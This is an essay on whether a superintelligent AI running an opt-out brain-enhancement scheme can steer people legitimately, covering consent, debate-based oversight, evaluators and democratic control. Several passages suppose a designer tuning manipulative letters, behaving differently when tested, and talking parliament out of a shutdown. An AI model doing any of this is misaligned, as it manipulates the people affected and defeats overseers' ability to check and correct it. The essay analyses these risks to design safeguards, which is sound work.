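In medical ethics, informed consent requires the doctor to explain the treatment and the patient to understand the explanation and agree freely. Patients often don't understand. Nguyen Thanh Tam and colleagues (2015), in *Participants' understanding of informed consent in clinical trials over three decades*, pooled 103 studies of people who had agreed to take part in clinical trials. About 76% understood that they could withdraw at any time. Only 52% understood that chance would decide which treatment they got, and 55% could name at least one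 risk. These figures hadn't improved in thirty years.

In *Patients' Expectations about Effects of Chemotherapy for Advanced Cancer*, Jane Weeks and colleagues (2012) surveyed 1,193 patients whose cancer had spread. Chemotherapy can prolong life at that stage, but it is very unlikely to cure anyone. Yet 69% of patients with lung cancer and 81% of those with bowel cancer didn't report understanding that a cure was very unlikely. Some may have been expressing hope, but patients who thought their doctor communicated very well were more likely to be mistaken.

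If readers of the enrolment notice are similar, most will understand that they can decline, but far fewer will understand how good the evidence is. A warm, well-written letter might even make them more confident than they should be.

The philosopher Onora O'Neill has argued for decades that openness is overrated. In *A Question of Trust*, her 2002 BBC lectures, she said that publishing more information can confuse people unless they can sort and assess it. She wanted people to trust those who deserve it, rather than simply to trust more.

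O'Neill also thinks fully specific consent is an illusion. In *Some limits of informed consent* (2003), she points out that people consent to a proposal under some description, and their consent doesn't extend to everything that follows from it. A man who agrees to "a treatment that improves memory" hasn't thereby agreed to "a treatment that makes old friends boring", even if one leads to the other. She thinks consent is still worth having because it helps protect people from deception and coercion. To provide that protection, a procedure should let people ask for as much information as they want and change their minds later. The health service can easily provide the information. But nobody can withdraw from a permanent treatment after having it, so the chance to withdraw has to come earlier, perhaps by trying a temporary version if one exists.

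### Arguments between equals

*Experts*, an essay by the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), lists five kinds of evidence a layperson could reasonably use to choose between two experts who disagree: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals by third parties, the experts' interests and biases, and their track records. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* contrasts this approach with trying to settle the disputed issue yourself, which is unpromising because the experts have so much more training.

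Goldman distinguishes claims that a layperson can't understand from claims that she understands but can't assess. The enrolment notice has hardly any claims of the first kind. Its readers know what "your memory will be better in forty years" means, but they can't tell from reading it whether it's true.

A layperson can learn something from a debate between experts even if she can't assess their arguments. If only one of them answers every objection, Goldman thinks this is some sign that that expert knows more. He is warier of quick and smooth answers, since well-coached witnesses give those too. A superintelligence could presumably answer any human critic instantly, whether or not its forecast was sound, so winning the debate would show only that it argues better than people do.

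The contest would be more informative if the critic were equally capable. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed training two AI systems to argue for opposite answers in front of a weaker judge, with a reward for winning. They hoped that defending a falsehood would be harder than exposing one.

Debate could also spare the judge from checking the whole argument. Suppose the case for the treatment has 1,024 steps, and the critic thinks one of them is wrong. The judge asks the critic which half contains the mistake, then which half of that half, and so on. After ten answers, the judge has only one step left to assess.

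Early experiments gave mixed support. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, had judges answer questions about stories that only the debaters could read and quote. Human judges got 88% right after a debate and 60% without one, while AI judges got 76% and 48%. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, also found that debate helped when the debaters had access to a text the judge lacked. The results were mixed when the judge had the same information but was a weaker reasoner. The enrolment case is mostly like this second situation, since people could have full access to the forecast and still not understand it.

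*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), by Engels, Baek and colleagues, estimated how often weaker systems could successfully oversee stronger ones in four games, measuring the gap in ability in Elo points, the rating scale used in chess. At a gap of 400 points, which would give the stronger of two chess players an expected score of about 91%, oversight succeeded 52% of the time in the debate game and between 9% and 14% of the time in the others. Success rates were lower still at larger gaps. A health service would want a success rate higher than 52% before altering the brains of 40 million people.

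Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) had people judge claims about COVID-19 in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*. Participants were about 10% more accurate after hearing two AI advisers argue than after hearing one. The improvement was 15% for people with mainstream views and about 5% for sceptics. This is encouraging, but fact-checkers already knew the answers, and an ordinary reader could follow the evidence.

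Debate also has a known failure. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano reported in *Debate update* (2020) that a dishonest debater can build an argument so tangled that the honest one knows it is wrong but can't locate the mistake. The halving procedure then never starts.

I expect a debate about the enrolment scheme to be useful for some disputes. If the critic says the letter left out a side effect described on page 212 of the trial report, anyone can check. But if the dispute narrows to whether a certain pattern of connections between brain cells causes boredom thirty years later, the judge still can't assess it, even though it is a single step.

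### When advisers agree

Someone who can't follow the debate might ask several AI systems what they think. Goldman warns about this with the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. If the guru endorses a claim, a thousand followers endorsing it too shouldn't make anyone more confident in it. A second opinion adds evidence only if the second adviser is more likely to agree with the first when the first is right than when the first is wrong.

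Some invented numbers show how much this matters. A woman starts out thinking the treatment is as likely to be bad as good. Each AI adviser always endorses a good treatment and endorses a bad one 20% of the time. After one endorsement, her confidence that the treatment is good should rise from 50% to 83%. If a second adviser makes its mistakes independently, its endorsement should raise her confidence to 96%.

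But suppose half of each adviser's mistakes come from a flaw that all of them share, because their developers trained them on much the same data. Two endorsements then justify only 90% confidence. A thousand justify 91%, and adding more advisers would not raise her confidence further.

Shared flaws are a problem with current systems. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 language models. On one set of test questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them, so better advisers may not be more independent.

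Goldman describes two ways a second adviser can be partly independent of the first expert. It can reach its view by a separate route, such as its own experiment, or it can start from the first expert's reasons and look hard for objections the first expert missed. Researchers could test for this independence by collecting flawed forecasts that had fooled the designer and counting how many the second adviser catches. If it catches hardly any, its agreement about the enhancement is very weak evidence, even if it has a different brand name.

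### A second opinion from one's own agent

A personal AI agent seems like the natural adviser because it works for the patient and can read every letter without tiring. It could help even if it didn't fully understand the treatment. In one calculation, a designer trying to maximize acceptances had to make its recommendations more informative when a rational person also had a second opinion that was right only 60% of the time. But the calculation assumed the designer couldn't influence that second opinion.

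AI agents are rather easy to nudge. In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026) sent 3,600 agents to an imitation online supermarket. The agents ran on six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and each had to choose between two products in each of six categories, such as tomatoes and coffee. In one version of the shop, a product in each category was already selected. In another, one of the products carried a label for highest customer satisfaction. The researchers varied which product they promoted, so agents unaffected by the nudge should have chosen the promoted product half the time.

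| | Little or no reasoning before acting | Extensive reasoning before acting |
|---|---|---|
| No nudge | about 50% | about 50% |
| Product already selected | 92% | 86% |
| Label about customer satisfaction | 96% | 98% |

Extra reasoning made agents slightly less likely to keep the default and slightly more likely to follow the label. The improvement on defaults came mostly from the larger models. Frey and Ethayarajh also cite recent experiments by Cherep and colleagues suggesting that nudges designed for people influence agents more than they influence people.

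The supermarket case may exaggerate the problem. Nobody had given the agents any preferences, so when the tomatoes looked much the same, they had no reason to switch. Choosing the product with the most satisfied customers is also fairly sensible. An agent whose owner had told it "I don't want anyone altering my brain" might have ignored both nudges. Still, the undecided reader of the enrolment letter may not have given her agent any clear preference. A line about satisfied patients could sway the agent, and she would then hear the letter's message again from a source she trusts.

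She could reduce the risk by giving her agent only the facts in a fixed format, or by asking it to argue against the treatment before recommending anything. Neither would help much if the designer could predict how the agent responds to both facts and wording.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Most patients rely on examiners to assess a surgeon's skill, and Goldman counts the resulting credentials as appraisals by third parties. He adds that these also rest on agreement, since examiners certify people who have mastered the methods and facts the examiners consider fundamental. No human examiner could certify a superintelligence in that way, but one could look at how the system behaves and what its developers know about it.

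Two leading AI companies have begun letting outsiders do this. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. The company's reasoning is close to O'Neill's. It can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, so it shows that material to experts and lets them publish conclusions that other people can use.

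The terms are fairly generous, as the journalist Dmytro Syzov (2026) describes them for the Ukrainian site InternetUA. Six METR researchers get company laptops, office space and roughly the same tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require them to remove information in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data or details of how it builds its models. METR may then say publicly whether it thinks the removals were justified.

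METR's report on how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research shows why the right to comment matters. Anthropic could remove any information that wasn't already public, and *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Because METR could disclose this, readers know they have to take much of the conclusion on trust.

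The arrangement also allowed the evaluators to disagree with the company. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), they agreed that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed a threshold meant to give early warning.

OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four organizations: METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. They publish their own findings, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six Apollo staff will spend four months looking for signs that models try to undermine the controls on them. They may publicly explain the limits they worked under.

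Critics called the access too narrow. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on an approved list. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Its evaluators can ask to speak to unlisted employees.

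The project closest to judging a nudge is a six-week review described in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. It examines how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception and manipulation, which still falls short of certifying a particular letter.

With similar access to the health service, evaluators could find out how many letters the designer of the enrolment scheme compared, whether it chose the one that readers understood best or the one they were least likely to refuse, and whether the notice matched its internal forecasts. A competent human could answer these questions by checking records and instructions. Michael Klenk's account of manipulation depends on this kind of information. But evaluators couldn't certify the forty-year forecast or guarantee that a woman's reasons for staying enrolled were her own.

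Examiners would also need to observe the system in use. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists "evaluation awareness" among the problems with testing only finished models. A system that can detect when it is being tested may behave differently otherwise. A designer that wrote balanced letters for its examiners could write less balanced ones for everyone else, so examiners should sample letters that people actually received.

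### Interests

An expert with something to gain is less believable than one without, and a patient who understands no pharmacology can still ask who paid for a drug study. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs in which 38% of nonprofit-sponsored studies reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies.

Asking what a designer stands to gain financially gives an incomplete answer when the designer is a superintelligence. It may own nothing and want no salary, but its developers trained it to pursue something, and a small error in that goal could matter more than a bribe. The people it enrols can't assume it is aligned, and they can't learn its goals from its finances.

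A person who cannot evaluate a design can look at the finances of the people involved, such as whether the company that built the system earns more when enrolment rises and whether the evaluators depend on that company for their income. Anthropic says in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that nobody has worked out a system for funding independent evaluation. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to spend at least $1 billion over five years on building up the field. That much money could pay for very good evaluators, but it could also make them reluctant to lose the client.

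Goldman thinks a bias shared by a whole field is harder to spot than an individual's financial interest, because everyone a layperson might consult has it. The philosopher Alexander Guerrero asks what we should do when every available expert may be biased or have interests that differ from ours, and suspects that this is our usual situation. It would be even more common if a few companies trained all the advisers. Someone who wanted a dissenting view of the enhancement might have to look for people who had refused it, and those people would know less about the brain than any of the machines.

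### What a track record covers

Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence a layperson has. His example is a prediction of an eclipse in Santa Fe, New Mexico, on 22 April 2130. Ordinary people can't tell today whether the prediction is right, but anyone in Santa Fe on that day will know. An expert who keeps getting such predictions right must know something, even if nobody else can follow the method.

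A superintelligence could build up an excellent record by making predictions that people can check for themselves. Suppose it predicts that a treatment will relieve back pain or raise people's earnings. People know whether their backs hurt, and they can read their own payslips. To find out whether the treatment was responsible, the health service could treat a random half of the volunteers first and compare them with the rest. Most people could understand the result.

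A prediction that the enhancement will give her a better life is harder for her to check. She would have to weigh sharper memory against duller friendships, and the enhancement may have changed how she weighs them. If the designer answers by reporting that her "life quality score" rose by 12%, it is judging its own prediction.

Success with back pain doesn't necessarily mean the designer is reliable where people can't check. Suppose the woman thinks there is a 70% chance that the designer is reliable about everything, a 10% chance that it is reliable only where people can check, and a 20% chance that it is just guessing and gets checkable questions right half the time. She then watches it get ten such questions right in a row. Guessing is now practically ruled out, and the chance that it is reliable about everything has risen to 87.5%, while the chance that it is reliable only where people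 can check has risen to 12.5%. A thousand more successes would barely change either figure, because both kinds of designer would pass every test.

Even an honest designer might be unreliable on questions where people can't check its answers. If its developers could correct its mistakes about pain and income but not about what makes a life go well, it might have learned to give accurate answers about the first two and merely convincing answers about the third.

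The best remedy is to make more of the forecast checkable. The designer could predict what will happen to treated people after one, five and ten years, including how often they will still see their old friends. Independent researchers should choose the questions, since the designer could pick easy ones. Checking the predictions takes time, and delaying a good treatment for ten years would be a serious loss.

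### Offers that people can't assess

Another response is that a benevolent superintelligence shouldn't offer some options at all, as Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in *Devil's Offers* (2008). He discusses John C. Wright's novel *The Golden Age*, where superhuman machines give citizens almost anything they ask for and the law forbids interfering with peaceful behaviour. A citizen can edit his own mind, and in one rash moment he can delete his judgment or his will. Nobody may then repair him without his consent, which he can no longer give.

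Yudkowsky thinks people should be free to make their own mistakes, but that giving them powers far beyond their own doesn't always help them. He would make the most dangerous things harder to get. If people had to learn the neuroscience before they could alter their brains, they might be wise enough by then not to do anything stupid. He also sees a difference between stopping people from using powers they have developed themselves and declining to give them such powers early.

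The enrolment scheme goes further than the offers in the novel because it gives people the treatment unless they refuse. Anyone who accepts Yudkowsky's argument should object to the default first. Whether they should also object to offering the treatment depends on how badly the treatment could go wrong. Improved memory seems much less dangerous than a button that deletes your will, though a permanent change to what bores you is closer to the button in danger than it sounds.

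His argument implies, awkwardly, that people who can't judge the offer can't judge a decision to withhold it either, and he accepts this. He asks whether someone dealing with a kind superintelligence is really in a better position to second-guess it. The question is fair if the person already knows the superintelligence is kind, but the people in the enrolment example are still trying to find that out.

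For people who can't evaluate the design, withholding the treatment has one practical advantage, which is that anyone who doesn't get it this year can get it next year, when more evidence is available. But four in ten adults would have signed up without a nudge, so in a country with 50 million adults, 20 million people would be waiting for something they want.

### Rules that anyone can check

People can also check some facts about how the designer presents the treatment without understanding why the designer recommends it. They would like to know more, but a few simple rules can remove specific opportunities to steer them.

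The most obvious rule is that accepting and declining should take equal effort, which could be a one-sentence reply for either. People who don't reply would go without the treatment, since they can still accept later and the treatment can't be reversed. Anyone can check this rule by trying both replies. Nobody would get the treatment through inertia, so the man who never opened his notice would remain untreated. The rule doesn't stop the notice's wording from persuading people who read it.

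The number of people who miss out on the treatment depends on how many answer. Requiring an answer produced almost as many organ donors as the opt-out default did, but a health service can't make everybody reply. If six in ten adults accepted the enhancement when asked, compared with the eight in ten who stay enrolled by default, ten million fewer people would get a good treatment.

Sending everyone the same letter would prevent the designer from exploiting individual weaknesses, for example by sending a widower a version about his wife's dementia. People can check that the letters are the same by comparing theirs with a published copy. If the designer secretly sent a different version to one adult in a hundred, a random sample of 300 adults would have about a 95% chance of including someone who received it. The sample would probably miss a version sent to only 500 people in the whole country,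 so it would be better if everyone's own software made the comparison automatically.

If personal letters raise enrolment by ten percentage points, as in the earlier illustration, the rule would deprive five million people of a good treatment. Even under the rule, the designer could search a million drafts for the letter that people are least likely to refuse.

Choosing the letter by lottery from a list of 20 that the designer didn't write would prevent that. People can watch a public draw without knowing anything about psychology. Under the earlier assumptions, the lottery would lead to about 4.4 million fewer enrolments than sending the best of a million letters. It might also pick an accurate but rather dull letter.

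A single draw wouldn't show how much the wording matters. To measure that, the health service could first send each of the 20 letters to 10,000 people, which would reveal differences of about two points or more. This test would be a small exception to the rule that everyone gets the same letter.

Finally, the designer could publish a log of the drafts it compared, how it scored them and which letter it sent. Before sending the letters, it would publish a digital fingerprint of the log, a short code that changes if anybody alters a single word. Anyone with the right software could then confirm that nobody had rewritten the log after complaints came in. They couldn't tell whether the designer had left out a draft or a motive. Embedded evaluators could catch some of these omissions by comparing the log with the running system.

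The main drawback of logs is the loss of privacy. A log of 50 million personalized letters would reveal a great deal about their recipients, so publishing it would be much easier if everybody had received the same letter. Logs don't directly reduce the number of people who get the treatment, although some readers may decline it when they learn how hard the designer worked on the letter.

These losses overlap, so we can't add them up, and they are losses only if the treatment is good. If it's bad, the people who miss out because of these rules avoid being harmed. Someone who is 90% sure that the forecast is right should want the extra enrolments unless a bad treatment would do more than nine times as much harm as a good one would do good. Nine times sounds like a lot for a sore knee, but not, I think, for a permanent change to the brain.

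## Consent, public control and law

Identical letters, equal replies and published logs limit how a designer can use its power to steer people, but they don't justify giving it that power. A cafeteria director gets hers from an owner who can dismiss her, and a health minister gets his from an election. In the enrolment example, the superintelligence simply runs the health service. Even if it discloses everything and the treatment works, people could reasonably ask who put it in charge.

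### Steering that people control

Schmidt (2017), in *The Power to Nudge*, answers critics who fear that nudging lets officials impose their will on citizens. He calls this alien control, meaning that one agent has the power to influence another's life and the other doesn't control that power. The critics argue that people can't control nudges they don't notice. Schmidt replies that a government can make its nudges transparent enough for citizens to control, and that a nudge they control isn't an imposition.

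Schmidt illustrates this with a case from the philosopher Philip Pettit. A man who wants to eat less sugar gives his partner the key to the candy cabinet, and can have it back at 24 hours' notice. The partner interferes with what he eats, but on his terms. Schmidt stresses that control takes more than consent. If the man had given the key away for good, he would have consented to the arrangement and then lost control of it. People can also have control without constantly exercising it. A rider who leaves the reins alone while her horse goes the right way is still in control, because she would pull on them if it turned.

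For a whole country, Schmidt follows Pettit's account of democracy. Voters elect the government, courts and regulators check it, and pressure groups that specialize in health or consumer affairs contest what it does. Officials must defend their policies with reasons relevant to every citizen. An individual doesn't need to have voted for a nudge, or even heard of it, as long as somebody acting for her could challenge it.

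Schmidt thinks nudges are no harder to control than other policies. Few shoppers know how European farm subsidies affect the price of their vegetables, and a switch from opting in to opting out is much easier to understand. The enrolment default is indeed easy to understand. But a pressure group can hire a farm economist who understands the subsidies, whereas no human understands the forty-year forecast or can tell why one letter gets fewer refusals than another. Schmidt's argument depends on at least some citizens being able to follow the policy well enough to say what is wrong with it.

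People also have to be angry enough about a nudge to campaign against it. *The Liberal Politics of Behavioral Enhancement* (Ivanković, 2019) discusses an objection by the political scientist Henry Farrell that bad laws provoke protest, while people either don't notice bad nudges or merely sidestep them. The enrolment scheme's one-sentence opt-out could make this worse, because the people who most dislike the scheme can leave it in ten seconds and then have less reason to campaign against it.

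Schmidt also argues for more public nudging. Food companies, gyms and internet firms already nudge their customers for profit, usually without telling them. A trick that works raises sales, and customers who leave in disgust rarely tell the company which trick put them off. Governments can ban such nudges or counter them, for example with traffic-light labels on food. By the same reasoning, a superintelligence under public control might protect people from private AI persuaders that human regulators couldn't keep up with. This is a good reason to want one, provided the public really controls it.

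### Kind masters and off switches

Pettit's theory of freedom explains why good intentions aren't enough. He defines freedom as the absence of domination, not just of interference. One person dominates another if he has a power to interfere in her choices that she doesn't control, whether or not he uses it. On this view, a slave whose kindly master never interferes with him is still unfree, because he lives as he likes only while his master allows it. An aligned superintelligence that nobody could stop would likewise dominate people, even if it never sent a misleading letter.

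Schmidt notes that Pettit approves of nudging that isn't unduly manipulative or deceptive, but adds that nudges can amount to a lot of control once they reach into many areas of life. A system that sets the defaults for health, pensions and schools would reach into most of them.

An obvious reply is that people could keep an off switch. If parliament can really suspend the system or overrule any default, the system steers people on parliament's terms, and the theory gives no objection in principle. Parliament wouldn't have to understand the forecast to control the system, just as a rider doesn't have to understand her horse's muscles to control the horse.

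Public control does depend on people noticing what the system is doing and wanting something different, though. A superintelligence could affect both. It would supply many of the reports that members of parliament rely on, and its letters could make voters fonder of the scheme. If it could shape what people wanted, they might keep full power to change or stop the scheme but never use it. An aligned system wouldn't seize power for its own sake, but if it thought a shutdown would harm people, it would have a reason to talk them out of one.

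Rost (2026) argues in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that a formal right to override a system is worth little without the practical capacity to use it. A health service that can't book an operation without the system lacks that capacity. It could keep some by always running a few hospitals without the system.

Parliament could protect its judgement in similar ways. It could collect its own figures on how treated people are doing, and hear from embedded evaluators whom the system doesn't brief. It could also make some decisions in advance, such as suspending enrolment automatically if more than a tenth of treated people tell an independent survey that they regret the treatment. The system couldn't then argue against suspension when the threshold was reached, though it could still influence how people answered the survey.

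Another safeguard is to let a minority stop the scheme. To avoid suspension by majority vote in a parliament of 300, a system would have to keep 150 members on its side. If 100 members could suspend it, it would have to keep 201. Rost describes a weaker version of this rule in the European Union. If national parliaments with a third of the votes object that a proposed law should be left to the member states, the European Commission has to review it. Twelve parliaments objected to a proposal in 2012, and the Commission withdrew it. But the Commission said it did so for lack of political support elsewhere, and the rules would have let it continue. A minority's power to stop the enrolment scheme would have to be binding, so 100 badly informed members could also hold up a good treatment.

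### Experts and bosses

In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the philosopher David Estlund imagines telling a would-be ruler, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A dietitian may know what I should eat, but she can't order me to eat it. Estlund's term for inferring authority from superior knowledge is the expert/boss fallacy.

He doesn't deny that some people know more than others about what a government should do, but he requires a justification for their power that is acceptable to every qualified point of view, and he expects reasonable people to disagree about who the experts are. People could reasonably dispute that a superintelligence knows whether a sharp memory matters more than old friends, even though few would dispute that it knows more about brains than they do.

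Estlund allows authority without actual consent in some cases. In his example, a flight attendant orders a passenger to help the injured after a plane crash. Estlund argues that the passenger can't escape her authority by refusing to accept it, because it would be wrong to refuse. This argument might cover a vaccine in a deadly epidemic, but it doesn't cover the enhancement, because nobody has a duty to improve their own memory.

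Joseph Raz's account of authority is much more favourable to experts. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), he treats authority as a service. Someone normally has authority over you if you would act better on the reasons you already have by following her directives than by relying on your own judgement. Suppose a woman wants only treatments that help her. She chooses correctly 70% of the time by herself, and would choose correctly 95% of the time if she followed the superintelligence. On Raz's account, this improvement would normally establish its authority over her in such matters, even if she didn't understand its reasons.

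But Raz limits authority to matters where deciding correctly is more important than deciding for oneself. A matchmaking system might pick better husbands than women pick for themselves, but it would still have no authority to tell them whom to marry. A treatment that helps people remember names looks like ordinary medicine, but one that changes whom they find boring is closer to choosing a spouse, where deciding for oneself matters more.

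Authority also varies from person to person. Raz says an expert pharmacologist may not be subject to the government's authority over drug safety, because she wouldn't do better by deferring to it. Similarly, the widow who is glad that some memories are fading may know her own reasons better than the system does.

In a 2006 article, Raz added that people must be able to know that an authority is legitimate, since otherwise they could follow the right one only by luck. Rost thinks a superintelligence would make this especially hard. People would have to compare how things went under its guidance with how they would have gone otherwise. Meanwhile, the system would be changing the conditions they were comparing and could shape the measures they used. Raz's route therefore works best for results that people can check independently, such as whether a treatment relieved their back pain, and worst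 for the forty-year forecast.

### Six tests of authority

Rost examines what happens to theories of authority when the ruler is far more able than the ruled. The test case is an artificial system with power over one defined area. Human institutions keep power over everything else, can suspend or dissolve the system, and must periodically renew its mandate. Rost assumes that the system at least tries to do its job and applies six tests, trying each on a human institution first.

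| Test | What it asks | Human example | Verdict on the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Can citizens assess and accept its reasons? | Sentencing software | Fails; needs new theory |
| Accountability | Can anyone make it explain itself and penalize it? | Central banks | In doubt; depends on technical progress |
| Corrigibility | Can people correct it or switch it off? | Roman dictators | In doubt; depends on technical progress |
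| Non-domination | Can people effectively contest what it does? | European Commission | Fails; needs new theory |
| Subsidiarity | Does it act only where lower levels can't? | Objections by national parliaments | Fails; better design might help |
| Resilience | Does the rest of government survive if it breaks down? | Financial regulation after 2008 | Fails; better design might help |

The legitimacy test draws on Rawls's requirement that political power rest on reasons citizens can follow. Rost distinguishes reasoning that people can't see from reasoning they couldn't follow even if they saw all of it. The sentencing software COMPAS was a simple model that its maker kept secret, so disclosure could have solved the problem, but even full disclosure wouldn't let people follow the reasoning behind the forecast.

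Non-domination fails for a similar reason. People dominated by a human institution can narrow its mandate or replace its officials, but if the domination comes from the gap in ability between them and the choice architect, there is no official to replace.

Rost's most useful observation is that these checks start to fail together. If a central bank explains itself badly, a legislature can still question its governor and eventually appoint a new one. With a superintelligence, all of these checks depend on whether the overseers can judge its performance. Suppose, using invented numbers, that three checks each miss an abuse 20% of the time. If they are independent, they all miss it 0.8% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). If they all rely on the same overseers understanding the same report, they could all miss it 20% of the time.

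The system's success undermines subsidiarity. A parliament that is happy with the system's work on memory may hand it pensions next, and then schools. Each transfer has a democratic vote behind it, but after enough of them, parliament has little left to decide. Rost thinks strict limits that courts can enforce might help, and that having several systems check one another might fix the lack of resilience.

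A critic could object that anything beyond human understanding was bound to fail Rost's tests, because they come from theories that assume citizens can understand their rulers. Rost answers that the same tests give mixed results for existing institutions. That shows the tests can distinguish between human institutions, but not that they suit a superhuman one. Rost partly accepts this, which is why two of the failures call for new theory. The analysis gives good reason to think that our present theories can't explain how a superintelligence would get legitimate authority, but it doesn't prove that one could never have it.

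### Advice, defaults and commands

Estlund's objection loses much of its force here because the enrolment scheme lets everybody refuse, whereas Rost's system gives binding orders. The two in ten adults who go without the treatment haven't had to obey anyone. A woman who reads the notice, thinks about it and stays enrolled has received something close to advice, and giving advice doesn't require authority over the person who receives it.

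For the man who never opened his notice, the default is more like a decision that the system made for him. It still differs from a command, because a refusal would have stopped it. But he didn't answer, so someone needed the right to decide how to treat his silence.

The objection from domination loses less force, because it concerns the power a designer has rather than the form its influence takes. About nine in ten Americans wear a seat belt in the front seat of a car, which nearly every state requires by law. A designer that could word a letter so that 98% of people stayed enrolled would get higher compliance with a default than those states get with a law. Drivers also know that the law is making them buckle up, and they can vote for candidates who would repeal it. Hausman and Welch, whom Schmidt quotes on this comparison, suggest that hidden influence on people's choices may threaten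 liberty more than punishing drivers who don't wear seat belts.

An adviser can also gradually become the decision-maker. In 2016, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult the risk-assessment software COMPAS, but not to let it determine a sentence. Rost points out that this distinction holds only while judges can form their own opinions. A judge who found that the software was right every time they disagreed with it might reasonably start deferring to it. Parliament could come to defer in the same way to a superintelligence that only offered advice.

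### Four ways of agreeing

If disclosure doesn't give the designer a right to steer people, perhaps those people's consent could. They could consent individually or as a group, either permanently or for a limited time.

The most personal form is consent in advance. When people register with a doctor, the health service could ask, "May we enrol you by default in treatments we expect to benefit you?" A patient who says yes is like the man with the candy cabinet, and she would have little ground for complaint when the enrolment letter arrived. But the designer could influence her answer through the wording, the timing or repeated requests. If she has a 10% chance of agreeing each time, ten requests give about a 65% chance that she will agree at least once. It would be safer for an independent office to ask once, in fixed words, before any particular treatment was on offer. She should also be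 able to change her mind until the treatment begins. A general yes from years earlier shouldn't be enough for a treatment that can't be reversed.

A standing right to an un-nudged format would protect people who don't want to be steered. They would get a plain yes-or-no form, and nothing would happen if they didn't reply. No format is free of influence, so this is a right to a format that the designer didn't choose. Its value depends on which format is the default. If people have to request the plain form, inertia will probably leave most of them with the designer's letters. If everyone gets the plain form unless they ask for nudges, the right becomes a requirement for advance consent. Somebody has to choose the default, and the plain form seems better because people who get it through inertia can still ask for nudges later.

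Neither arrangement settles what should happen to people who never fill in forms, but a vote can. Voters don't have to understand the forecast to decide whether silence should count as consent, and they know at least as much as the designer about how they want their health service to treat them. People on the losing side could still decline the treatment.

The designer might sway the vote as well. If its campaign leaflets had as large an effect as the best of a million letters did in the earlier calculation, they could raise the vote for the default from 46% to almost 55%. The designer should therefore stay out of the campaign, apart from publishing its forecast in a fixed format and answering questions from both sides in public. The drawback is that voters would hear less from the participant that understands the treatment best.

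Schmidt thinks local bodies can often control nudges more effectively than national ones. Regional votes would also help by leaving many untreated people to compare with the treated ones, since probably only some regions would keep opting in.

Finally, the designer's authority could expire unless parliament renewed it. Inertia would then work against the designer, whose power would end if nobody acted. Roman dictators had a six-month limit, and Cincinnatus resigned in 458 BC after sixteen days. Modern emergency powers, however, have tended to outlast their emergencies, as Rost recounts.

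Expiry dates work less well the more persuasive the designer is at renewal. If parliament grants four years at a time and a bad scheme has a 50% chance of renewal each time, it will last eight years on average. If the designer can raise that chance to 90%, the average is 40 years.

By then, if eight in ten adults have had the treatment, it may also have affected how most voters judge it. Officials could count treated and untreated people's votes separately, which would at least show whether a scheme was popular only with people it had already changed. Letting a scheme expire can't reverse a permanent treatment either, so the first vote matters more than the renewals.

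Some influence on these decisions is harmless. People who vote for the scheme because it cured their neighbours are responding to how well the designer did its job. Agreement means much less if the designer also wrote the question, chose when to ask it and knew what the answer would be.

### What the law forbids

The European Union's AI Act is among the few laws that deal directly with AI systems that manipulate people. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists harmful manipulation and deception first among nine banned practices. The ban, in Article 5(1)(a), took effect in February 2025. Going by the summaries from two law firms, DLA Piper (2025) and Wiggin, it applies only if all of the following are true:

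1. An AI system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
2. Their objective or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
3. People make a decision that they wouldn't otherwise have made.
4. This causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* adds that the Commission's guidelines treat the causal link between these elements as a separate condition. The non-binding guidelines, published in February 2025, also exclude "lawful persuasion". According to Privacy World's *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025), this means persuasion that is transparent and respects people's autonomy.

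Disclosure isn't a complete defence, because recital 29, in the Act's explanatory preamble, also covers techniques that people are aware of but can't control or resist. But Article 5 almost certainly wouldn't prohibit the enrolment default. The default changes what four in ten adults do, but it is disclosed, people can refuse it in one sentence, and it causes no significant harm if the treatment works.

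The tuned letters are a closer case, because a designer that picks whichever wording gets the fewest refusals might well be using a purposefully manipulative technique. But the ban still applies only where harm is likely, so it doesn't cover a designer that manipulates people into something good for them. This makes sense for a law that has to leave room for ordinary advertising. It also means the law mainly protects people's welfare, while Estlund and Pettit are concerned with who has the right to decide.

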